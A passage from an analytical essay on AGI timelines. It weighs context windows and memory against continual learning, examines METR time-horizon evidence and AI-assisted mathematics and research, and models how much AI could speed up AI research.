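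Memory is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Reading the whole year once takes about 7.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train Grok-3, and a thousand chips could do it in half an hour. But the model has to go through the entire cache again for every token it writes. The 41 chips can do that about 40 times a second while serving a single AI employee. At $4 per chip-hour, that employee costs about $160 an hour, which is too much for most office work but cheap for a top researcher.

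Newer designs need less memory. In gpt-oss, every second layer attends only to the last 128 tokens, and storing the year's context would take about 0.9 terabytes. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values it stores, which would bring the total to about 1.7 terabytes. Its successor, V3.2, also reduces computation. For each new token, a small network that needs little compute picks 2,048 earlier tokens, and the main attention heads attend only to those.

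An AGI might not need a record of the whole year. People forget nearly all the words they hear at work, and if the useful part of a year fits into 100 pages of notes, it takes up less than a tenth of a million-token window. But nobody can tell in advance which details will matter, so the model might need the full transcript. Some of what an employee learns is also never put into words. A good editor, for example, may be unable to explain why one cut works better than another. If much of a job is like that, even a complete transcript might not teach it, and the model's parameters would have to change. Notes, full transcripts and parameter changes have very different costs, and researchers have no agreed way to find out which one a given job requires.

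### Advertised length and usable length

Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that longer contexts are "an engineering and inference problem" rather than a research problem. Patel was doubtful. Context windows had grown from about 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023, then stayed in roughly the same range for two years, and users reported that models got worse as the context filled up. Amodei said this may happen because a company trains a model on short contexts and then sells it with a longer one.

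Patel also asked whether training on longer contexts would use up compute that could have gone into more examples. Amodei didn't answer, but with ordinary attention it certainly would. If the model in the table trains on texts of a million tokens, the average token has half a million predecessors. Attention then takes about nine times as much compute as everything else, so the same amount of compute covers about a tenth as many tokens.

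In early tests of long contexts, models had to find one odd sentence hidden in a long text. They soon did this almost perfectly, partly because the question shared words with the sentence. Ali Modarressi and colleagues removed that clue in "NoLiMa" (2025). For example, the text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The researchers tested 13 models with advertised context windows of at least 128,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens, 11 of them got less than half their short-text scores. GPT-4o, one of the best, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

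Usable length has since improved quickly. In MRCR v2, a harder retrieval test, a long conversation contains eight near-identical requests, and the model must reproduce the answer to one of them. Google reported in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro scored 77% on conversations of up to 128,000 tokens but only 26% at a million, the model's advertised context length. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5% at a million tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6, released less than five months later, scored 76%. That supports Amodei's view that this part of the problem is engineering.

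Models are better at finding a passage in their context than at learning from it. CL-bench, which researchers at Tencent and Fudan University published in February 2026, gives models material they can't have seen in training, such as an invented legal system or the manual for a new programming language, and sets problems that depend on it. GPT-5.1, the best model at the time, solved 23.7% of them. The marking was strict, since an answer had to meet every criterion, and stronger models have come out since. Still, most of the contexts would have fitted easily into the context window, so these failures had little to do with its length.

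### Can a model with fixed parameters learn a job?

Amodei argues that present methods may be enough because training gives a model far broader knowledge than any person has, and the model can pick up the rest from its context. He described learning in context as like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He said a million tokens can amount to days of human learning. He expects to get most of the way to his "country of geniuses" without continual learning, but said there was a good chance that Anthropic or another company would solve continual learning within a year or two, meaning by early 2028.

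Patel's doubts come from trying to delegate work to language models. He employs video editors who spend months learning what he and his audience like. He has built tools that use language models to pick the best clips from a transcript, and he rates the results at about seven out of ten. He still hires people for such jobs because he can't help a model get better at them over time. In a 2025 essay, "Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner", he compared using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving written notes to the next one. No set of notes would let a beginner play well. He estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 an AI would learn a white-collar job as easily as a person does.

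Amodei replied that Anthropic's engineers rarely complain that Claude hasn't worked at the company for a year. Patel thinks software is a special case, because the codebase is a written record of most of what a new programmer has to learn. Amodei thought this supported his view, since a model can read in minutes what takes a person six months to absorb.

Both points seem right, which suggests that the answer differs from job to job. Where a good record exists, a long context can replace much of the learning. Companies could also record far more than they do now, for example by letting an AI sit in on every meeting, but that would not capture knowledge that nobody expresses.

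Sutton, who wants AI to learn from experience throughout its life, has a more basic objection. As Patel paraphrased it, a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need specially built training environments to learn to use Excel or a web browser. Amodei granted that models need far more data than people and called this a puzzle, but guessed that it doesn't matter. He thinks pretraining falls somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because a network starts from random numbers while a baby's brain already has a lot of structure. In his view, the environments are meant to produce general ability, just as training on text from across the internet let GPT-2 do things GPT-1 couldn't. If he is right, companies should need fewer new environments for each new skill over time. If they still have to build one for every software package in 2028, Sutton's objection will look much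 stronger.

A system with fixed parameters can still learn. Shivam Garg and colleagues showed in 2022 that a transformer, given examples of a linear function it had not seen before, could predict new values about as well as the standard statistical method, with no change to its parameters. It is still unclear how much a model can learn this way and how long the learning lasts.

People can learn a skill without remembering that they practiced it. After brain surgery in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. He still got steadily better at tracing a star while looking in a mirror over three days of practice, though each day he had no memory of having done it before. A diary could have replaced some of the memory he had lost, but it would not have replaced his ability to learn a skill through practice, which is the kind of learning in Patel's saxophone example.

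### Methods that change the notes, the cache or the weights

Letting a model keep notes is the least resource-intensive way to give it a memory, but the model may ruin the notes if it has to rewrite them repeatedly. "Agentic Context Engineering" (Qizheng Zhang et al., 2025) describes notes that grew to 18,282 tokens and raised accuracy from 63.7% to 66.7%. At the next rewrite, the model cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, lower than with no notes. The paper's remedy is to have one model attempt the task, a second identify what went wrong, and a third add or edit individual entries without changing the rest. This raised scores on tasks for AI agents by an average of 10.6%.

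Models can still fail at long tasks when they are able to store notes. Vending-Bench, a 2025 test by the company Andon Labs, had models run a simulated vending machine business for more than 20 million tokens, close to the working year above, with a short context and tools for storing notes. The best models usually made a profit, but every model had runs in which it forgot orders or misread delivery dates, and its management of the business then broke down. These breakdowns weren't clearly connected to when the context filled up, so at least for the models of early 2025, something other than a lack of memory was going wrong.

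Another approach keeps the long text outside the model. In December 2025, Alex Zhang and colleagues at MIT proposed a "recursive language model", which writes small programs to search the text and runs copies of itself to read parts of it. On one task that required comparing entries throughout a long text, GPT-5 scored below 0.1% when it read the text directly and 58% with this method.

The cache can also be made smaller. Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues at Stanford (2025) had a model generate questions and answers about a set of documents, then used them to train a much smaller cache, which they call a cartridge. With the cartridge, the model answered questions about as well as it did with the full cache, using 38.6 times less memory. At that ratio, the working year would take about 200 gigabytes, roughly the memory of one chip, but they tested the method only on documents of up to 484,000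 tokens.

Other designs replace the growing cache with a small network that learns while the model reads. Google's Titans, from the end of 2024, has a memory network M that learns to produce a token's value v when given its key k. Its error is

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

After each token, the computer adjusts M's parameters in the direction that reduces this error. Surprising tokens produce larger errors, so they change the memory more than predictable ones do. Each adjustment also carries over part of the adjustments for recent tokens, and old contents gradually fade. Titans handled retrieval tests of more than two million tokens, though with small models.

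"End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context" (Arnuv Tandon and colleagues, December 2025) describes a model that has an ordinary short attention window and keeps training some of its layers to predict the next token in the text it is reading. An earlier stage of training prepares it to learn well in this way. A version with 3 billion parameters gained as much predictive accuracy from longer contexts as a transformer with full attention did, and it ran 2.7 times as fast at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at retrieving an exact detail from far back, roughly as people remember the gist of a text but forget its wording.

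These methods don't necessarily carry anything over to the next job. Doing so requires changing the model's lasting parameters, and the old problem with this is that a network trained on something new tends to lose what it knew. In October 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta measured this loss by teaching a model new facts and then retesting it on general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training, but by only 11% when they updated just the few memory slots that the new facts activated much more than other text did. The model learned the new facts equally well both ways.

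A model can also write its own training material. In SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT published in June 2025, a model reads a passage and writes study notes. A copy of the model then trains on the notes, and reinforcement learning rewards notes that lead to better answers without the passage. Accuracy rose to 47.0%, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage itself. But the model still forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones. In January 2026, Idan Shenfeld and colleagues reduced this kind of forgetting. In their method, the model attempts a task without help and learns to match what it would have written with a worked example in its context. A single model learned several skills in turn this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

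At least one company already retrains a model on feedback from real use. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, said in September 2025 that it updated its code-completion model several times a day based on which suggestions programmers accepted. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. This works because the feedback arrives within seconds and hundreds of millions of times a day, whereas Patel's video editor gets a few comments a week from one person.

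Storage would not prevent developers from giving each customer a separately trained model, because a full copy of Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, less than a fiftieth of the cache for a working year. Researchers have not yet published a demonstration that any of these methods lets a large model keep getting better at one job for months. GPT-5 scored zero for this ability under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI.

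### How METR measures time horizons

The best evidence that AI might do without continual learning is that models complete longer and longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the usual measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, it then runs each model about eight times on every task and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

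P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the time a person takes, h is the model's time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a horizon of four hours succeeds at four-hour tasks half the time and at one-hour tasks 80% of the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, and a model may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

The original study found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. On that version of the test, GPT-4's horizon was less than four minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's was more than five hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours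 on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

The trend is more reliable than the individual figures. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in version 1.1 that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that they could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The check couldn't rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

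A tenfold increase in the time horizon doesn't always represent the same improvement. Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond that. A model's horizon could therefore rise from 2 to 30 minutes with little real progress. The best models made that move around 2024, which may explain some of the apparent speed-up then, but it can't explain the growth since.

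### What the longer tasks leave out

Even if a model can do 27 hours of skilled work without prior experience of the task, that is only weak evidence that learning on the job matters less than Patel thinks. For every task in METR's suite, the model gets written instructions and the files it needs, and METR times people who are also new to the problem. The suite therefore doesn't compare newcomers with people who have had six months in the job.

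Kwa and colleagues have some evidence on how large that value is. They gave real problems from METR's software to contractors who were skilled programmers but new to the code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the success of AI models matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. At that ratio, work that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take someone who knows the code between one and a half and five and a half hours. The ratio is rough because it comes from a handful of problems at one organisation, but it suggests how much a time horizon may overstate what an AI could take over from an experienced employee.

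Figures from inside the companies are similar. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. That implies a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. If OpenAI measured the tasks by how long its own researchers would need, the contractors' disadvantage alone could explain the gap.

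Missing knowledge of a company's systems probably doesn't fully explain why AI agents fail at some of its work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks on the software that runs its models. It calls this pattern a "jagged frontier". Both kinds of work require knowledge of OpenAI's systems, so missing knowledge can't explain why the agents do so much better at one than the other.

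Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a bigger gap at the higher standard of 80% success. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as the one on OpenAI's internal tasks and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Naam is right that people shouldn't read METR's chart as a measure of ordinary work, but an 80% horizon is very sensitive to bad tasks. If 15% of real assignments are impossible or too vague to do, a model has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam also compares a measured figure with one he estimated from a different index.

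Models are also weak at judgement. METR's November update included tasks that no program can mark. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR to use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on the design task, while every model a year earlier was clearly below it. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

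The lack of continual learning does not explain every way in which models fall short of employees. Bad judgement on a first attempt is a different failure from not improving by the fiftieth, and a new employee with poor judgement may never develop good judgement. Models can also do worse than employees in areas that have nothing to do with memory. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, though they were growing at a similar rate.

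The growth in time horizons is good evidence that models can do long, well-specified jobs without changing their parameters, but weak evidence about jobs that people get better at over months, because METR's tasks don't include any.

An experiment could test whether notes and context can substitute for continual learning. A company could give an AI agent one job for six months, with fixed parameters and as much context, note-keeping and retrieval as it can use, and hire a person to do the same work. Every month, both would do a new batch of equally difficult tasks, and so would a fresh copy of the agent that had only the documents available on the first day. If the experienced agent's lead over the fresh copy kept growing as fast as the person improved, notes and context would be an adequate substitute for continual learning in that job. If the agent improved for the first few weeks and then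 levelled off while the person kept improving, they wouldn't be, even if the agent was still better than the person at the end, because its advantage would have come from what it knew at the start.

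## Whether AI systems can find new ideas, including the missing ones

If AGI needs an ingredient that nobody has invented yet, how soon it arrives depends partly on whether AI can help invent that ingredient. Many sceptics have argued that a language model, however large, only recombines what it has read, which would leave people to find every missing ingredient themselves. If the sceptics are wrong, AI can help find them, and the need for breakthroughs may delay AGI much less than it seems to.

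In 2023 Patel asked Amodei why models that had memorised so much human knowledge had not made a single new connection that led to a discovery. It was a good question at the time. The view behind it implies that bigger models would know more and still discover nothing, a prediction that events could prove wrong.

### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics is the cleanest place to test this, because experts know which problems are open and a computer can check the proofs.

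Even a perfect score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark run by Epoch AI, would show skill at solving problems, not an ability to find new ideas, because the people who wrote the problems already knew the answers. Research mathematicians wrote its hardest problems, known as Tier 4, and Epoch AI kept nearly all of them private. The best model solved about 5% of them in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, QbitAI reported, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

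According to GeekRadar, an internal OpenAI model solved an open problem by disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in six papers dated 4 December 2026. The conjecture held that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere continuously also matches it smoothly, with no creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that match it continuously but not smoothly, and proved the main result in Lean. Mathematicians had proposed candidates for decades, but had only been able to show that some of them were ordinary spheres.

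Two weeks earlier, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had come much sooner than forecasters expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that just before the announcement, Metaculus users expected a solution in about 2035, and as recently as July they expected one in the 2040s, though some probably hadn't updated their forecasts. When someone asked Claude for the chance of success within 40 days, it answered 0.05%.

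### Who supplied which ideas

One way to state the Riemann hypothesis uses a sum over the whole numbers up to X, in which each power of a prime p contributes ln p and every other number contributes 0. The total is close to X, and the hypothesis is that the error is never much larger than √X.

Mathematicians had long known how to prove a version of the hypothesis for function fields, a simpler number system. Sergei Stepanov found an elementary method for it in 1969. To bound the number of points N on a curve, he constructed a function of degree d that has a zero repeated m times at each point. A function of degree d has at most d zeros, counting repeats, so N × m ≤ d, and a larger m gives a tighter bound. Mathematicians usually show that a zero is repeated by differentiating the function. They can't differentiate a whole number, so it was unclear how the method could work for ordinary primes.

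In a letter quoted by Mowshowitz, Levent Alpöge described how he and Claude got around this. Alpöge had them work on combining two very different ideas in a toy setting, and he chose the corresponding real setting. After that, he wrote, Claude "began to leave me in awe". They wanted to chain together many theta lifts, operations that turn a function with one kind of symmetry into a function with another, so that each lift would do the job of one repeat of a zero. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which is a million in a row for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians, though he added, "And yet, what else could it be?" He counted tens of such contributions.

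So Alpöge chose the direction and Claude supplied many of the steps, including some that startled a leading number theorist. OpenAI's work was also involved, since Alpöge's timeline of the advances starts with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October and ends with the generalized hypothesis on 16 November.

*Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude* (Marcus, 2026) focuses mostly on the human contribution. Marcus calls the result truly amazing, but thinks that current AI could not have found it alone, and that an AGI would not have needed an exceptional mathematician to guide it for months. He is probably right on both counts, but the prediction that models would discover nothing was still wrong. Stepanov's method and theta lifts were both in the literature, and connecting them in a way nobody had thought of is exactly what Patel was asking for in 2023.

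Yuan Cao makes a narrower sceptical argument, that a model with fixed parameters can't add a new concept to the ones it has stored. The Riemann proof doesn't settle this, because hardly anyone understands the proof yet. As McBurnett (2026) notes in *After the heroes*, it came as 17 million lines of Lean that no human has read through, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". A 76,000-line version followed within days, and Alpöge expects much more simplification. Cao's claim will be hard to defend if mathematicians extract a new concept from the proof and start using it on other problems, but he can still maintain it if the proof turns out to be a very long chain of known techniques.

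### Weaker results elsewhere

Progress outside mathematics is less even. The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. Human judges decide whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. At first, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3%, about twice the figure for GPT-6 Astra. Agents have improved very quickly, but the best one still falls short on most projects.

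The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models control a simulated humanoid robot. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks. This success rate is remarkable for a general-purpose language model but would be unacceptable in a warehouse.

François Chollet designed his ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system learns something new. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. Leading models scored below 5% when the test came out in March 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% eleven months later. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses small games without instructions and scores players on how few moves they need compared with people. The leading models scored below 1% at release, although people could finish every game. Given how quickly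 scores rose on ARC-AGI-2, the ARC-AGI-3 results may be out of date by December.

Models also need far more data than people. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of about 13, while Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as much. The BabyLM competition asks researchers to train models on no more words than a child hears. In its first round, in 2023, the winning entries scored higher on the organisers' tests than models trained on trillions of words. Those tests mostly cover grammar and basic comprehension. Models can apparently learn grammar from little data, but nobody has shown that they can learn the knowledge and reasoning of a large model from so little.

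Extra compute can make up for some of the missing text. In "Pre-training under infinite compute" (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford trained groups of models on the same 200 million tokens many times over, with strong safeguards against memorising them. Their standard method would have needed about five times as much text to reach the same loss. That helps a company that is running short of text, but it closes very little of a 100,000-fold gap. The comparison with children is also a bit unfair, because a child sees and handles things as well as hearing words.

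The most relevant weak result is on judging research proposals. In TASTE, an August 2026 test by Baig, Joren and Benton, a model reads two AI safety research proposals and picks the better one. Over 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a person and 50% for random guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

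With only 92 pairs, luck typically moves a score by about five points in either direction. So the 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, and a score slightly below chance may just be luck. But the gap between the models and people is too large for luck to explain, and newer models have not closed it.

### Do checkable answers explain the pattern?

A common explanation is that AI does best where someone can check the answer. Such work suits reinforcement learning, and checking also helps after training. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000, and that its attempts are independent. In 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is

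1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ = 99.3%

and Lean picks out the right one. If there were no checker, the model would have to guess which of its 5,000 attempts to submit.

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses a language model to propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score each new version, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also sped up a calculation used to train Google's Gemini models, cutting their training time by 1%.

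Ease of checking doesn't fully explain which tasks models do well on. A computer can score the ARC-AGI-3 games and the humanoid episodes, yet models did much worse on them than on proofs. One difference is that models can retry a proof without penalty, while retrying in a game uses up moves, and a robot that has dropped something may not get a second chance. The Remote Labor Index fits the explanation even less well, since it relies on human judges and scores still rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. Companies may have found ways to train on such work using other models as judges, or skills learned on checkable tasks may carry over.

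If AGI requires ideas that are still missing, they are harder to check than a mathematical proof but easier to check than a business strategy. Researchers can check a new training method by training a model with it and measuring the result. A small test takes minutes, but a convincing one may take months and a large share of a company's chips.

### How much AI is speeding up AI research

The most detailed outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

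METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before relies on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores since October 2025 have risen at 1.9 times the rate of the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the ratio dropped to 1.4, perhaps because the index had scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

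METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI supplies 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast, the same figure that Lifland and colleagues calculated. What METR published is also compatible with AI making progress only 1.2 times as fast, which follows from the lower estimate of 1.4 if AI is responsible for half of the increase.

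Outsiders can't easily narrow this down, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions, but outsiders have to rely heavily on its judgement. METR wrote that even with full access, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

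The public part of the data can be read in other ways. The pseudonymous LessWrong user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that it fits a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at about 1.6 or 1.7 times the old rate. Such a jump would come more from model size than from AI help. dprkay suspects that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently. Two of the 11 researchers quoted in the assessment also mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest cause. Another preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, but Anthropic redacted it.

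Still, the estimate contradicted what many informed people had expected. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the METR team itself had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump with no change of pace, but that Anthropic's unreleased models make this reading hard to defend.

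Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the speedup is plausibly due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already met the threshold, though she had not worked on the assessment or seen the redacted parts. Four days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models.

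None of this shows that AI is finding the ideas. METR reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". AI can double the pace of research by writing code and running experiments for people who still decide what to try, but the work it doesn't speed up limits the gain. If a researcher spends half their time coding and half thinking, coding ten times as fast makes the research 1.8 times as fast overall, and instantaneous coding would only double its pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may be smaller for messier work.

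### Choosing the next experiment

TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, tests the thinking part of AI research. They set eight open-ended research tasks and recruited 24 experts. On each task, an expert or a model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent did all the programming, so a model gained nothing from being a better programmer than a person.

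When Jaffe and Sherburn compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best expert attempt on each task, the model was 2.3 times as efficient with the compute used for experiments. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, a model three or four months older would have roughly equalled the best human attempts.

TASTE and TasteVal both test research judgement, but their results seem to conflict. In TasteVal, the model learns from each experiment and can abandon a bad idea at once. In TASTE, it gets no feedback and has to predict what experts would think of a proposal that nobody has tried. The models may be good at searching but poor at judging in advance which search is worth starting. Their judgements may also simply differ from the experts' on safety research, where opinions vary more than on most subjects. Even the experts would agree with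 the labels only about three quarters of the time.

Eight tasks is a small sample, and all of them had to be cheap enough for Jaffe and Sherburn to run many times. Experts also don't do their best work when they spend only a few hours on an unfamiliar problem. But TasteVal is the best direct evidence that models can do more than carry out experiments that people have designed.

### Could today's systems invent their successor?

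Sarma and colleagues report a stronger claim from sceptics that current systems may be unable to invent the architecture that would succeed them. If today's models lack an ability that original research requires, they may be unable to work out how to build that ability.

A process can produce something with an ability that the process itself lacks, as evolution produced human minds without understanding anything. In 2021 David So and colleagues at Google used a simple evolutionary search, with no language model, to look for better versions of the transformer. The best one, Primer, cut the compute needed to train a 500-million-parameter language model by a factor of four. However, Primer was still a transformer, and biological evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce human minds.

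AI systems don't have to find new ideas alone. The Riemann proof needed a person to recognise a promising direction and a model that could pursue it much further than he could. A researcher with a vague idea about continual learning might use AI in the same way, and would have the answer sooner even if no AI could have started the project.

How much automated research helps depends on what kind of idea is missing. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, attributes past gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to the accumulation of many small changes, rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. Automated researchers are well suited to finding small changes because they can try thousands. But Hans Gundlach and colleagues credit the transformer with most of the gain they could explain, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen expects the remaining ideas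 to be even deeper than the transformer. AI has a much weaker record of finding ideas that big than of finding small changes.

After 2026, the claim that models can't originate anything is no longer a reasonable argument that they can't invent their successor. They may still be unable to do so for some other reason, since no AI is known to have come up with an architecture that replaced the transformer. Learning from less data would be a good test case, because Sutskever and Sutton both consider it central, a computer can measure it, and people have worked on it for years with limited success. If AI systems found a method that closed most of the gap between models and children in the data they need to learn, they would have found one of the ingredients that sceptics say is missing.

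### What may still limit automated research

AI companies already have trouble getting enough chips for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models. If AI multiplies the number of researchers a hundredfold, they will all compete for the same chips.

A simple formula gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose research output is proportional to

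Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ

where L is the amount of research labour, C is the compute available for experiments, and a measures how much labour matters relative to compute. The table shows how much faster research would go if AI increased L while C stayed the same.

| Increase in research labour | Labour matters more (a = 0.7) | Equal (a = 0.5) | Compute matters more (a = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
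| 100 times | 25 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 times | 126 | 32 | 7.9 |

Nobody has measured the parameter *a* well, so a thousandfold increase in labour could speed up research by a factor of 8 or of more than 100. The formula can also overstate the speedup, because it assumes that labour can replace compute without limit. If a training run that can't be shortened takes a fifth of the time between an idea and a usable result, the whole process can become at most five times as fast.

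Better judgement has the same effect as more chips. If the efficiency measured in TasteVal kept doubling every three months, it would grow sixteenfold in a year, while Genewein and colleagues estimate that compute for the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. The efficiency can't grow that fast for long, because answering a question must take some minimum number of experiments. But the trend suggests that a shortage of chips will hold back AI systems doing research less than it would hold back the same number of human researchers.

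Running the AI researchers also costs money. dprkay notes that in August 2026, the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by AI use were each using at least $7,500 worth a day at list prices, about double the figure from five weeks earlier. Even if OpenAI's real cost is a tenth of that, it could afford only a few more doublings unless prices fall. Prices have been falling, and Genewein and colleagues estimate that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload will drop at least fourfold a year.

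Some forecasters expect a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson earlier warned that gains that depend on scale might stop when compute stops growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, tries to work out how much this matters. He starts from r, defined as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs.

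Once AI does all the research, doubling the efficiency of the algorithms doubles the amount of research the same chips can do. Whether progress then speeds up depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when total research effort doubles. Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before only if r is above 1. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes about 21% less time, and progress keeps accelerating. If r is 0.7, each takes about 35% longer, and progress keeps slowing down.

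Companies may overestimate r because their compute was growing while they measured it. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model, which makes the new algorithms 3.3 times as efficient. But in an intelligence explosion, the company would not have had the extra compute. If it had trained the 2026 algorithms with only 10²⁵ FLOP, the 2025 algorithms could have matched the result with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the relevant efficiency gain is 2.5-fold.

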